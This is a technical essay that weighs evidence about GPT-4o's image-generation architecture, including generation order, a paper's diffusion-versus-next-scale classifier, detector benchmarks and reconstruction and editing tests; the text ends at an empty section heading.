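For the larger of two LlamaGen models, the adaptation took about a quarter as much computation as the original training. The model's Fréchet inception distance on ImageNet worsened from 2.63 to 3.91, but it can now fill holes in a picture and extend the picture past its edges. The user now supplies the order. With $\sigma=(1,2,\ldots,n)$, the adapted model works in raster order, and its pictures would appear from top to bottom, like those of a model trained only in that order.

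A raster-order model can also be trained on random orders first. Pramanik, Sghaier and colleagues describe one, RAR, whose developers began with random orders because the variety helped training, then gradually returned to raster order.

Their own method lets the model choose. At each step, the program considers every empty position and fills the one where the model is most confident of a token:

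$$l_i^*=\arg\max_{l}\,\max_{v}\;p_\theta(v\mid l,\text{tokens so far})$$

Here $l$ is a position and $v$ a possible token. The order differs from picture to picture. Further training on orders chosen this way improved the Fréchet inception distance on ImageNet from 2.39 to 2.17, and human judges preferred the new pictures to the original any-order model's 64 per cent of the time. The researchers argue that beginning with the easy parts helps because an autoregressive model can't go back to correct an early mistake.

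Order may matter more for continuous tokens than for discrete ones. On Hacker News, zaptrem wrote that MAR and a larger successor, Fluid, worked worse in raster order than in random order, and that a similar attempt with music had suffered from accumulating errors. If GPT-4o generates images in raster order, that is a small reason to doubt that it closely resembles MAR.

OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o to generate images in many orders and still used raster order for new pictures, perhaps to show users finished rows early. Another order would suit edits, since the model could keep the tokens outside a marked area and generate only those inside it. But Yan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's brush tool, which lets users mark an area to change, regenerated the entire picture. GPT-4o may have been unable to regenerate only part of a picture, or OpenAI may have wanted edits to be able to change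 shadows and reflections outside the marked area.

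## The classifier that labelled GPT-4o's images as diffusion

ChatGPT's animation may not show how GPT-4o makes a picture, so Yan and colleagues looked at finished pictures. They trained a classifier to distinguish images from two kinds of generator, and it labelled GPT-4o's images as diffusion. The result bears on the third of the five questions, how tokens become pixels.

### The experiment

Yan and colleagues released their paper on 3 April 2025, nine days after the launch and almost three weeks before developers could buy access to the generator. To collect images in bulk, they wrote a script that operated ChatGPT much as a person would. Under their setup instructions, the user enters the screen coordinates where pictures appear in a settings file. The script opened a new window for each prompt, so that earlier requests could not affect later pictures, and saved the results.

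The researchers compared two hypotheses. The first is that GPT-4o uses next-scale prediction, which the sharpening on screen had suggested to them. The second is that it is an autoregressive model with a diffusion decoder. To train the classifier, they generated 10,000 images with an "AR-based head" and 10,000 with a "diffusion-based head". Both sets used the same prompts from GenEval, which has 553, so each prompt supplied about 18 images per set. Sharing the prompts kept the classifier from separating the sets by subject matter.

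The trained classifier "consistently" identified GPT-4o's images as diffusion-based. The researchers call this strong empirical evidence that GPT-4o has a diffusion head.

The paper's text and the repository's README leave out most of what a reader would need to judge that claim. Neither names the two generators, and both describe the classifier only as a standard binary one. Neither gives its accuracy on held-out images or the number of GPT-4o images it labelled. They also omit the share it labelled as diffusion, so "consistently" could mean 85 per cent of them or all of them.

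The autoregressive images presumably came from a next-scale model, since the first hypothesis is about next-scale prediction and the researchers conclude against "VAR-like architectures" in the abstract. The original VAR generates images from ImageNet categories and can't follow written prompts, so they would have needed a related text-to-image model such as Infinity.

The classifier was probably very accurate on the two generators it was trained to distinguish, but that is easy to achieve. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* reports that classifiers can easily tell apart two diffusion models of comparable quality, so they must be using something more specific than whether an image came from a diffusion model. If Yan and colleagues used one generator for each class, their classifier could have learned the quirks of those two generators and very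 little about the families they belong to.

### A classifier with only two answers

A two-way classifier has to choose one of its classes, even for a picture that resembles neither. With equal numbers of training images, an ideal classifier gives a picture $x$ the score

$$D(x)=\frac{p_D(x)}{p_D(x)+p_N(x)}$$

where $p_D(x)$ is the probability of that picture under the diffusion generator and $p_N(x)$ its probability under the next-scale generator. Only the ratio of the two affects the score. If $p_D(x)$ is $10^{-9}$ and $p_N(x)$ is $10^{-12}$, the classifier is 99.9 per cent confident in "diffusion", although neither generator would plausibly have made the picture.

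The classifier would also give a photograph one of its two labels, so running it on photographs would have been an easy and useful check. If it had labelled them diffusion, the label would mean little more than "lacks the marks of this particular next-scale generator".

The classifier's classes included neither MAR nor the design of the first DALL·E, which generates tokens in raster order and decodes them in a single pass. MAR's single-pass decoder is of the same type as those in latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed representation before decoding it. So the classifier might well label MAR's images as diffusion, even though MAR has no diffusion decoder.

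*D³QE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether a classifier trained on next-scale images can recognise raster-order images as autoregressive too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained several detectors to separate real photographs from images by LlamaGen, a raster-order model, then tested them on generators absent from the training data. The test sets were half real and half generated, so chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

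| Detector | LlamaGen (raster) | Janus-Pro (raster) | VAR (next-scale) | Infinity (next-scale) | GLIDE (diffusion) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 99.9 | 95.7 | 50.3 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 50.2 |
| LNP | 99.5 | 99.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 59.4 |
| NPR | 100.0 | 93.7 | 56.9 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 55.3 |
| UnivFD | 89.9 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 71.7 | 85.0 | 79.3 |

CNNSpot was almost perfect on both raster-order models and no better than chance on both next-scale ones, so a detector of this type can work on one kind of autoregressive image and fail on another. LNP did better on Stable Diffusion than on either next-scale model, and NPR did far better on GLIDE than on VAR. But NPR also did well on Infinity and badly on Stable Diffusion, so the results give no consistent ranking of which generators' images are most alike. Yan and colleagues' classifier could put a raster-order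 generator's images in either class, depending on which two generators it was trained on and what it learned from them.

Zhang and colleagues also built a detector around a trait that should be unique to images made from discrete tokens. They ran images through LlamaGen's tokenizer and counted how often each code appeared. The common codes appeared three to five times as often in generated images as in real ones. After training on LlamaGen's images, the detector averaged 82.1 per cent on seven autoregressive models, 78.6 per cent on diffusion models and 83.7 per cent on generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator with no discrete tokens. Uneven use of codes is therefore a sign that an image is generated, but a poor guide to the method used.

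A more direct method exists for autoregressive models, but it needs access to the model. Damm, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *PRADA*, convert an image into a candidate model's tokens and compare how probable each token is with and without the caption $c$:

$$\Delta(x_t,c)=\log p(x_t\mid c,x_{<t})-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

A small function, fitted separately for each candidate, turns these values into a score. The program attributes the image to the candidate with the highest score. If no score is positive, it reports a real image or an unknown model. With text-to-image models, it named the right source 96.3 per cent of the time. This method can report an unknown model, which Yan and colleagues' classifier could not, but it requires the model's own probabilities. Computing those for GPT-4o would take its weights, and anyone who had them would not need to infer its architecture.

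### How far the label should move an estimate

Suppose that a raster-order model with a token decoder would also get the diffusion label 80 per cent of the time. Even if a diffusion decoder always got that label, the evidence in favour of the diffusion decoder would be

$$\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{diffusion decoder})}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{token decoder})}\le\frac{1}{0.8}=1.25$$

Someone who thought the two designs equally likely should move from 50 per cent to at most 56 per cent. This conclusion depends heavily on the 80 per cent, which is invented because nobody has published the real figure.

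| Chance that the untested design also gets the label | Greatest support for a diffusion decoder | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 80% | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| 95% | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |

Classifying more images from the same generator probably adds little evidence, because they share a decoder, a size and whatever processing follows. If the classifier mistakes one of them for diffusion, it will probably make the same mistake with most of the others. If each image from the untested design had an independent 80 per cent chance of the diffusion label, 20 images would all get it only about once in 87 tries, but the shared features make independence unlikely. It is safer to treat the whole batch as one observation and to read the 80 per cent as the chance that a generator of the untested design would get the diffusion label consistently.

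The result is better evidence against next-scale prediction, because the classifier was trained on examples of it. But a next-scale model from OpenAI would have its own tokenizer and decoder, so the classifier could still mislabel its images. If it mislabelled 30 per cent of unfamiliar next-scale generators as diffusion, the result would favour diffusion over next-scale prediction by at most 3.3 to 1. OpenAI's token counts, which differ between portrait and landscape pictures, are a stronger reason to doubt next-scale prediction.

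The diffusion label also can't show whether GPT-4o predicts tokens in sequence, because an ordinary diffusion model with no autoregressive part should get the same label. Yan and colleagues take the autoregressive half of their conclusion from OpenAI's statements, and they have a separate basis for claiming that the tokens are continuous.

### What the classifier could have detected

Many open diffusion models are latent diffusion models, which produce the final image with an ordinary single-pass decoder. If Yan and colleagues' diffusion images came from such a model, their classifier may have learned to recognise that decoder. It would then have been distinguishing between two single-pass decoders, one from a diffusion model and one from a next-scale model, and neither is the kind they suppose GPT-4o has.

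Decoders do leave traces, and very specific ones. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, passes an image through an autoencoder (an encoder and its matching decoder) and measures how much it changes. An image that came out of the same decoder should hardly change, because it already has the form that the decoder produces. If $R(x)$ is the copy and $\phi$ is a vision network's description of an image, the score is:

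$$s(x)=-\log\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(R(x)))\bigr)$$

A high score means little change. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of real photographs, the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2 identified 95 per cent of that model's images, but only 21 to 26 per cent of those from versions 1.3 and 1.4, whose decoder is closely related. Two versions of the autoencoder for SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, differ only slightly in their weights, but one identified 7 per cent of a set of SDXL images and the other identified all of them.

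A classifier that relies on such traces may therefore detect only one version of one decoder, and it could give either label to images from a decoder that was not in its training data. Pandey also found that Stable Diffusion 2's decoder matched 91 per cent of the images from Midjourney v5, a commercial generator whose design is secret. This result is more specific than Yan and colleagues', but Pandey still draws no conclusion from it about Midjourney's architecture.

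DALL·E 3 is the most relevant case because it has a diffusion decoder made by OpenAI. Pandey predicted that the consistency decoder OpenAI released would identify DALL·E 3's images. It identified 34.5 per cent of them, hardly more than the 32.5 per cent for two other decoders. When Pandey compared the images with cropped photographs instead of shrunken ones, an SDXL autoencoder did twice as well as OpenAI's decoder. Pandey suggests that the decoder's added noise may prevent it from reproducing its own output, and can't confirm that DALL·E 3 ran exactly the released version. Either way, a diffusion decoder from OpenAI may not leave the same traces as an open diffusion model.

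Other evidence suggests that some classifiers detect diffusion itself. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of large vision networks, using real photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested the classifiers on images from ten diffusion models, nine of which were not used in training. One of the nine, PixelDiT, has no autoencoder. The classifier built on the largest network separated PixelDiT's images from real ones almost perfectly.

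To find out what these classifiers were using, the researchers ran a diffusion model partway backwards on real photographs, which made them noisy, and then ran it forwards again. The results looked like the original photographs, but the classifier's score moved towards "fake" even when the model had run only a small part of the way backwards. The traces were mostly in the low and middle frequencies, meaning broad variations across the picture rather than fine texture. Passing photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without any diffusion only reduced the share that the classifier correctly called real from 97.9 to 95.5 per cent.

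If Yan and colleagues used a classifier of this kind, their result is more persuasive, because the classifier might have detected denoising regardless of which decoder followed. But Cozzolino and colleagues tested only diffusion models, so they do not show that autoregressive images lack the same traces. The results for UnivFD, which also uses a large vision network, give reason to doubt that they do. After Zhang and colleagues trained it on LlamaGen's images, it did about as well on diffusion models (78.4 per cent on average) as on autoregressive ones (79.6 per cent).

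Other detectors depend much more on the autoencoder. In edited photographs, frequencies change even in the parts left untouched. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, attribute about 97 per cent of that change to the autoencoder and less than 2 per cent to the denoising network. The phrase "standard binary classifier" could describe either kind of detector.

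heise online raised a different objection, that OpenAI might have managed to give an autoregressive model the good qualities typical of diffusion. One way to do that would be to train it partly on pictures from diffusion models, which it would then learn to imitate. This could mislead a classifier that relies on lighting, colour or composition. It is less likely to mislead one that relies on fine traces, since those depend on the network that produces the final pixels.

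### Size, file format and upscaling

A property unrelated to the decoder could also have produced the label if the two training sets differed in that property and GPT-4o's images resembled the diffusion set in that respect. Image size is an obvious candidate. GPT-4o's square images are 1,024 pixels wide, as are those of several open diffusion models. If the next-scale images were 512 pixels wide and the software shrank every image to a common size for the classifier, the classifier could have separated the sets by how much their images had been shrunk.

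Researchers have made this kind of mistake before. Pandey found that every real image in Chameleon, a collection of real and generated images from the web, was exactly 500 pixels wide. Only one of the 11,170 generated images was, so a program could separate the two groups almost perfectly by width alone. In GenImage, another widely used collection, the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage had partly learned to recognise image size and JPEG compression. When the researchers removed the differences in size and compression, two detectors improved by more than 11 percentage points on generators they had not trained on.

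File format can be just as revealing even when all the files are JPEGs. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which every real face had one compression table and the generated faces all had another, so the file header alone was enough to tell them apart. The researchers had already raised the possibility of such a problem but measured it only after a review prompted them to.

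Yan and colleagues do not describe the sizes or formats of their training images. The GPT-4o images came through ChatGPT, while the researchers presumably made the others on their own computers, so any compression by ChatGPT would have affected only the GPT-4o images. The classifier may also have detected watermarks, since some software for Stable Diffusion adds an invisible one. Colour might have played a part too. Yan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's images tend towards warm yellows and oranges, and the classifier could have used this if their diffusion generator's images had a similar tendency.

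Yan and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o has a built-in super-resolution step, which enlarges a picture and adds detail. GPT-4o returned sharp pictures even when they asked for blurry ones. When they uploaded a blurry picture and asked for it back unchanged, GPT-4o sharpened it. A super-resolution step would explain this, but so would training mostly on sharp pictures, an alternative they mention elsewhere in the paper. A diffusion decoder that has learned to invent crisp detail might also produce these results.

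An upscaler would complicate the classifier's result, because it replaces the pixels that the decoder produced. The simplest upscaler doubles a row of pixels $u_1,u_2,\ldots$ by keeping each one and inserting the average of every neighbouring pair:

$$x_{2k}=u_k,\qquad x_{2k+1}=\tfrac12(u_k+u_{k+1})$$

The difference between each pixel and the average of its two neighbours is exactly zero for the inserted pixels. For the original pixels, it is half of what it was in the small picture, and usually not zero. The differences therefore alternate along the row between zero and some other value, a regular pattern that a classifier can easily learn. Upscalers based on neural networks do not produce exact zeros, but they often leave other repeating patterns. Decoders also enlarge a small grid into a big picture, so they can leave similar patterns.

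Resizing also weakens existing traces. When Pandey shrank Midjourney's images to a quarter of their width before testing them, the score's ability to separate them from real photographs fell from 0.99 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Enlarging an image may not do as much damage, but it also changes the pixel grid on which the traces depend.

Suppose GPT-4o produced a 512-pixel image with a token decoder and then enlarged it. If the classifier had learned to recognise its next-scale generator by some fine trace and to label everything else diffusion, it would label the enlarged image diffusion. It might also mislabel an image from a next-scale model this way, if the upscaler had erased the trace.

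The upscaler could also be a diffusion model. OpenAI built two for DALL·E 2, which enlarged pictures from 64 to 256 pixels and then to 1,024. The diffusion label would then be correct for the upscaler but not for the decoder before it. This design would be similar to one with a diffusion decoder, because a diffusion model that turns a rough picture into a finished one does much of what a diffusion decoder does. But a token decoder would already have turned the tokens into pixels, and the label can't rule that out.

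Researchers could easily test the upscaling explanation by enlarging some of the classifier's own next-scale images with common upscalers, including a diffusion-based one, and checking whether the label changes.

### The seven detectors

To support the idea of a super-resolution step, Yan and colleagues tested seven detectors that separate generated images from real ones. They ran the detectors on GPT-4o's GenEval images and on real images from an existing collection.

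| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CNN-spot | 73.81% |
| UnivFD | 75.58% |
| CLIP (LoRA) | 77.81% |
| NPR | 78.25% |
| DRCT | 88.24% |
| Effort | 94.75% |
| FakeVLM | 99.60% |

They write in the text that most of the detectors, including Effort and FakeVLM, exceed 95 per cent, but in the table only FakeVLM does, and four of the seven are below 80 per cent. GPT-4o's images were detectable in April 2025, but most of these detectors would have made too many mistakes to be reliable.

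The scores also do little to identify the decoder, because a detector trained on one family of generators can recognise images from another. UnivFD recognised diffusion images after training only on those of LlamaGen, an autoregressive model. So although most of the detectors had trained on GenImage, whose generated images come mainly from diffusion models, their partial success on GPT-4o's images doesn't show that its decoder is a diffusion model.

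NPR's score matters most for the super-resolution idea because NPR was designed to find traces of upsampling. In their text, Yan and colleagues write that NPR detects GPT-4o's images with 99 per cent accuracy and treat this as support for a built-in upscaler, but their table gives 78.25 per cent.

One of the figures may simply be out of date or a mistake. But both could be right if the 99 per cent covers only GPT-4o's images and the table's figure covers real images too. With equal numbers of each, NPR would have classified 57.5 per cent of the real images correctly:

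$$\frac{99+57.5}{2}=78.25$$

It would then have flagged 42.5 per cent of the real photographs as generated, so a flag would be only about 2.3 times as likely for a GPT-4o image as for a photograph.

NPR has flagged images this readily elsewhere. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) reports that it flagged all the SDXL images in one collection and 98.4 per cent of those from DALL·E 2, but also 94.4 per cent of the real photographs. It flagged only 15.5 per cent of DALL·E 3's images, although DALL·E 3 produces images by enlarging a compressed representation. Because NPR flagged photographs far more often than DALL·E 3's images, its 99 per cent result for GPT-4o is weak evidence of an upscaler.

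Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* that existing detectors do worse on images from OpenAI's later model gpt-image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. A new decoder could have caused this, but so could better training or different processing of the finished files. Detectors also tend to do worse on any generator newer than their training data.

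### Agreement with the whiteboard

The best argument for Yan and colleagues' conclusion is that it agrees with OpenAI's whiteboard diagram, in which diffusion produces the pixels. The classifier's only input was images, so the diagram could not have directly influenced its labels. Agreement between two unrelated methods is more convincing than either method alone.

Yan and colleagues knew about OpenAI's diagram, however. They reproduce it in the paper, call it an "easter egg", and use it to support the second hypothesis before they describe the classifier. It may have influenced which designs they compared, and they left out raster order with a token decoder, which would have made the test most informative. They also chose the generators, the classifier and when to stop adjusting it. Researchers who expect a certain answer can easily look harder for errors when they get a different one. There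 is no sign that they discarded an unwelcome result, and a next-scale label would have been just as publishable because it would have contradicted OpenAI's hint.

How much the classifier adds can be written as a product. With $B$ for the board, $L$ for the label, $H$ for a diffusion decoder and $\bar H$ for its absence:

$$\frac{P(B,L\mid H)}{P(B,L\mid\bar H)}=\frac{P(B\mid H)}{P(B\mid\bar H)}\times\frac{P(L\mid H,B)}{P(L\mid\bar H,B)}$$

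The last fraction is the number by which the classifier's result multiplies the odds for someone who already knows about the board. Suppose this person, because of the board, puts the odds in favour of a diffusion decoder at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the last fraction is 1.25, the odds become 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. If the researchers' expectations made a diffusion label more likely whether or not the decoder uses diffusion, the fraction is even closer to 1.

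Yan and colleagues released the GPT-4o images they collected, so another team could repeat the experiment without generating new ones. That team could add raster-order generators and real photographs, give every file the same size and format, and decide what result would count against a diffusion decoder before running the classifier on GPT-4o's images.

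## What reconstruction and editing tests say about the tokens

OpenAI's statements and token counts are consistent with either discrete or continuous tokens. Several research teams tried to find out which kind GPT-4o uses by giving it a picture and asking for the same picture back, or for one small change. Any details missing from the copy might reveal how GPT-4o represents pictures.

A copy made this way depends on more than a tokenizer. With $x$ for the original and $c$ for the instruction, the steps are roughly:

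$$u=E(x),\qquad z\sim p_\theta(z\mid u,c),\qquad \hat{x}=D(z)$$

An input encoder $E$ turns the picture into something the transformer can use, the transformer samples new image tokens $z$, and a decoder $D$ turns those into the copy $\hat{x}$. Researchers test a tokenizer alone by decoding the encoder's output directly, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-4o. The input encoder may also be unrelated to the tokens the model generates. Janus-Pro, for example, has one encoder for understanding pictures and a separate tokenizer for generating them.

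### The argument for continuous tokens

Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to return pictures unchanged, and the copies often differed noticeably from the originals in lighting, colour and people's identity. They reason that GPT-4o probably doesn't use a discrete tokenizer, since discrete tokenizers are known for strong and stable reconstruction. They add, citing the 2025 tokenizer paper UniTok, that making image tokens discrete can impair a model's understanding of pictures.

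The point about understanding matters only if GPT-4o uses the same tokens to interpret and generate images. UniTok is itself a discrete tokenizer designed to overcome that problem, so it is an odd source for the view that a capable model must use continuous tokens.

Yan and colleagues then propose four complete designs for GPT-4o, which all produce the picture with a diffusion head and differ only in the visual encoder. They show the four in a diagram but do not argue for any one of them. They also compare GPT-4o's tokens to those of MAR, but because MAR has no diffusion decoder, the comparison is evidence only about the kind of token GPT-4o uses, not about the diffusion head.

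The argument depends mostly on the claim that discrete tokenizers make good copies, which another team tested on a large scale.

### VTBench

*VTBench* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares more than twenty versions of open tokenizers, most of them discrete, by encoding pictures and decoding them again. The general reconstruction task uses 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels and 100 of various sizes. A second task uses 100 pictures full of fine texture. The third tests lettering with 100 posters for invented films and 100 images of scientific abstracts, and also includes translations of the abstracts into Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Korean.

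GPT-4o took part as a reference. The researchers told it to "recreate the exact same image without any alterations" and scored the result like the others. Their main measure of accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for ordinary 8-bit pictures is:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{typical pixel error}}$$

Higher scores are better. For lettering, a language model read the text in the original and the copy. The error is the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the original text.

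| System | Tokens | PSNR, large pictures | PSNR, fine texture | PSNR, posters | Character errors, posters | Character errors, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen (16-pixel version) | Discrete | 28.6 | 21.9 | 27.4 | 49% | 95% |
| Infinity (larger version) | Discrete | 37.6 | 31.1 | 39.3 | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Continuous | 38.5 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Continuous | 41.5 | 41.5 | 44.4 | 5.2% | 0.2% |
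| GPT-4o | Unknown | 15.4 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 1.8% | 49% |

(LlamaGen's tokenizer worked at 512 by 512 pixels in the texture and lettering tasks, and the others at 1024 by 1024.)

Lin, Geng and colleagues conclude that continuous tokenizers have a clear overall advantage, which contradicts the premise of Yan and colleagues' argument. If poor copies were evidence of token type at all, they would suggest discrete tokens.

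The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discrete tokens, however, because the tokenizers also compress by different amounts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 represents a 1024 by 1024 picture with 262,144 numbers, or about 4.2 million bits at 16 bits each. LlamaGen's tokenizer uses 4,096 codes of 14 bits each, or about 57,000 bits. Infinity's tokens are discrete but hold far more information than LlamaGen's, and on large pictures Infinity comes within one point of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The amount of information the tokens hold seems to matter at least as much as whether they are discrete.

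GPT-4o's score is too low for either kind of tokenizer to explain. Its PSNR of 15.4 corresponds to a typical error of 43 brightness levels out of 255. The equivalent error for LlamaGen is 9, and LlamaGen had the lowest score on large pictures apart from FlowMo, which produced corrupted pictures at that size. Most of GPT-4o's error must come from something the tokenizer tests leave out.

Misalignment is one likely cause. GPT-4o can crop or rescale a picture while copying it, and PSNR compares pixels at the same position. Suppose that 4 per cent of the pixels on a white page are black and that the copy has every letter right, but shifted far enough that the letters no longer overlap with the originals except by chance. The score would be:

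$$-10\log_{10}(2\times0.04\times0.96)\approx11.1$$

GPT-4o's copies of the abstracts had a PSNR of 11.3. Their character error rate was 49 per cent, so they also had wrong letters, which PSNR alone could not have shown.

GPT-4o reproduced the words on posters well but the pixels badly. In the main results, its character error rate was lower than any discrete tokenizer's. When two other text-reading systems were used for the measurement, Infinity did better, with error rates of 0.4 and 0.2 per cent against GPT-4o's 1.9 and 1.7 per cent, but GPT-4o still beat all the other discrete tokenizers. Its letters were mostly correct but in the wrong places, as one would expect from a model that reads a title and draws it again.

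### Restored text

In an appendix, Lin, Geng and colleagues use a related test to argue that GPT-4o has a unified autoregressive architecture "rather than a diffusion-based pipeline". They gave GPT-4o and three other editing models images of abstracts too blurred for people to read and asked for exact copies. The other models mostly reproduced the blur, while GPT-4o returned clean, fluent text. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what text the original image contained, its answer closely matched the text in its copy.

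VTBench describes GPT-4o's transcriptions of the blurred abstracts as hallucination guided by knowledge of language, on the assumption that the images contain no readable characters. But one transcription matches, almost word for word, the real abstract of a Microsoft paper on the language model BitNet b1.58 2B4T, published on 16 April 2025. VTBench's abstracts all come from that day, three weeks after the launch of 4o image generation, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have memorised this one. The blurred image must have kept enough information for GPT-4o to read most of the abstract, though knowledge of language presumably helped, as it helps a person read bad handwriting.

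The test is good evidence that GPT-4o's understanding of a picture affects the copy, but much weaker evidence that it generates images autoregressively. A chat model could transcribe the text and pass it to a diffusion model that is good at lettering, and the result would look the same. The three rival editors may have kept the blur because they were worse at reading, regardless of how they generate pictures.

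The researchers also had GPT-4o add a long sentence to a picture of a blackboard and then remove part of it. GPT-4o matched the style of the existing writing and filled in the background behind the deleted words. The researchers take the precision of these edits as a sign that one autoregressive model both interprets and generates the picture, but a separate image model with access to the picture and the request could also make such edits.

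Their hypothesis also conflicts less with a diffusion decoder than the phrase "rather than a diffusion-based pipeline" suggests. Later in the appendix they consider two possible tokenizers for GPT-4o, a next-scale one like VAR's or one with a diffusion-based decoder. They prefer the next-scale tokenizer because it suits the way language models handle input and output. An engineer might choose it for that reason, but no test result supports the idea that GPT-4o uses it, and OpenAI's token counts are evidence against that idea.

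### The bus and the deer

In *UniWorld-V1*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked how GPT-4o encodes an uploaded picture. They distinguish two types of encoder. The encoder half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of continuous tokenizer that Stable Diffusion uses, keeps the information a decoder needs to rebuild the pixels. A semantic encoder, such as Google's SigLIP, learns by matching pictures with their captions, so it keeps mainly what a picture is about.

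For their editing test, the researchers uploaded a photograph of a bus and asked GPT-4o to turn the advertisement on its back blue. Two pieces of text moved from the top right corner to other positions. They argue that VAE features would have kept the text almost exactly in place.

They also added noise to a photograph of a dog and asked GPT-4o to remove it. GPT-4o restored the dog at a noise level of 0.4 but produced a deer at 0.6. When they showed the noisier picture to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that interprets images, both described it as a deer. Lin, Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o probably uses a semantic encoder, since a VAE would have preserved the animal's outline.

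Both examples are striking, but the paper doesn't report how often either result occurs. The deer also has a simpler explanation. If two different models identify a deer in the noisy picture, the chat model may have put the word "deer" in its request to the image model, which could then draw one whatever encoder it had. A VAE preserves noise along with outlines, so a model with VAE features would still have to infer what was under the noise.

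The bus is better evidence, because there would be no reason for a chat model's prompt to move the text. But a model can have accurate positions without using them. The researchers' own system, UniWorld-V1, is an example. It encodes pictures with Qwen2.5-VL and SigLIP and generates them with FLUX, a diffusion model. Early in the second stage of training, it only reconstructed the picture it was given. After 5,000 to 10,000 steps, it began to use the picture as a source of cues and follow instructions. The encoders stayed the same throughout, so training alone can turn a model that copies pictures into one that redraws them.

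UniWorld-V1 shows that a semantic encoder can support editing. On the image-editing benchmark ImgEdit-Bench, it scored 3.26. Step1X-Edit, which uses a VAE, scored 3.06, and GPT-4o scored 4.20. UniWorld-V1 also has weaknesses that resemble GPT-4o's. SigLIP processes pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, which the researchers consider too low a resolution to reproduce every detail in a picture 1,024 pixels wide. When they tried using only Qwen2.5-VL's visual output, the results were inconsistent with the original picture.

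Even if the UniWorld-V1 paper is right about GPT-4o's input, the output tokens could be semantic or VAE-based. The UniWorld-V1 model itself takes in images through a semantic encoder and generates them through FLUX's VAE.

### What OpenAI charges for an uploaded picture

OpenAI's documentation supports their conclusion about the input better than the two examples do. According to *Images and vision*, OpenAI charges for a picture uploaded to gpt-image-1 much as it does for one that GPT-4o only has to interpret. The software shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 512 pixels, then counts 65 tokens plus 129 for each 512-pixel tile. A square input counts as 194 tokens, while a high-quality square output counts as 4,160.

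If these charges reflect how the model works, gpt-image-1 normally takes in pictures through the kind of encoder that chat models use for understanding. A 1024 by 1024 picture loses three quarters of its pixels before encoding. That could explain why GPT-4o copied the large titles on posters well but failed on the small print of the abstracts, and why it changed faces.

In July 2025, after the three teams had published their first results, OpenAI added a high-fidelity setting for edits. A developer who replied to the announcement quoted the documentation as giving 4,096 and 6,144 extra input tokens, which is 64 × 64 and 96 × 64, without the extra token per row. The documentation now lists the same counts as for high-quality outputs. OpenAI seems to have corrected it to match a real sequence, which makes it more likely that the setting feeds the model the same kind of tokens that it generates.

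OpenAI (2025) told developers that the setting preserves faces "far more accurately than in standard mode". The coarse input therefore probably caused some of the earlier drift, although OpenAI may also have trained the model further to use the extra tokens.

The high-fidelity setting does not make the model copy pixels. In the forum discussion of the announcement, a developer complained that gpt-image-1 still re-created the whole picture when given a mask marking the area to change. In another thread, *GPT Image 1 Input Fidelity*, a developer used the setting while changing a woman's hair and blouse, and the result was still cropped.

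### Four sources of drift

Chen and colleagues found similar drift when they asked GPT-4o to repair pictures. Removing rain from a photograph of a polar bear turned the background pink. When GPT-4o filled in a missing area, it also changed intact parts of the picture. InstructIR, a model built for restoration, kept the pixels consistent.

Although they had declined to speculate about the architecture, they write that such inconsistencies are less common in diffusion models and suggest "a distinct generative paradigm". Yan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. They think a diffusion head would help explain why a local edit changes the whole picture, because diffusion models can struggle to confine a change to a small area. The drift is weak evidence about the architecture if it supports both readings.

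At least four things could cause it.

The input encoder may discard details, which the transformer then has to fill in. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o sometimes preserves many details. In one edit by Chen and colleagues, an aeroplane kept its logo and lettering, and in some of GPT-4o's pictures of a given subject, the subject looked pasted in from the original.

Even if the transformer has every detail, it samples new tokens from a probability distribution, and a slightly different choice early on can affect every token after it.

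The decoder may be unable to produce the exact original from any tokens. *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation* describes a control with no uploaded picture to encode. A request for a completely black picture produced one with a range of low but non-zero pixel values. A request for a picture divided into five coloured regions produced one that looked right but contained 22,716 different colours. Some of the inaccuracy must therefore arise after the input stage.

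**Post-training** may have taught the model to improve pictures. Human raters tend to prefer sharp, warmly lit pictures, so a model trained on their preferences might sharpen and warm a picture even when asked for a copy. UniWorld-V1 changed from copying pictures to redrawing them, which shows how strongly training can affect this behavior.

### Tests that could separate them

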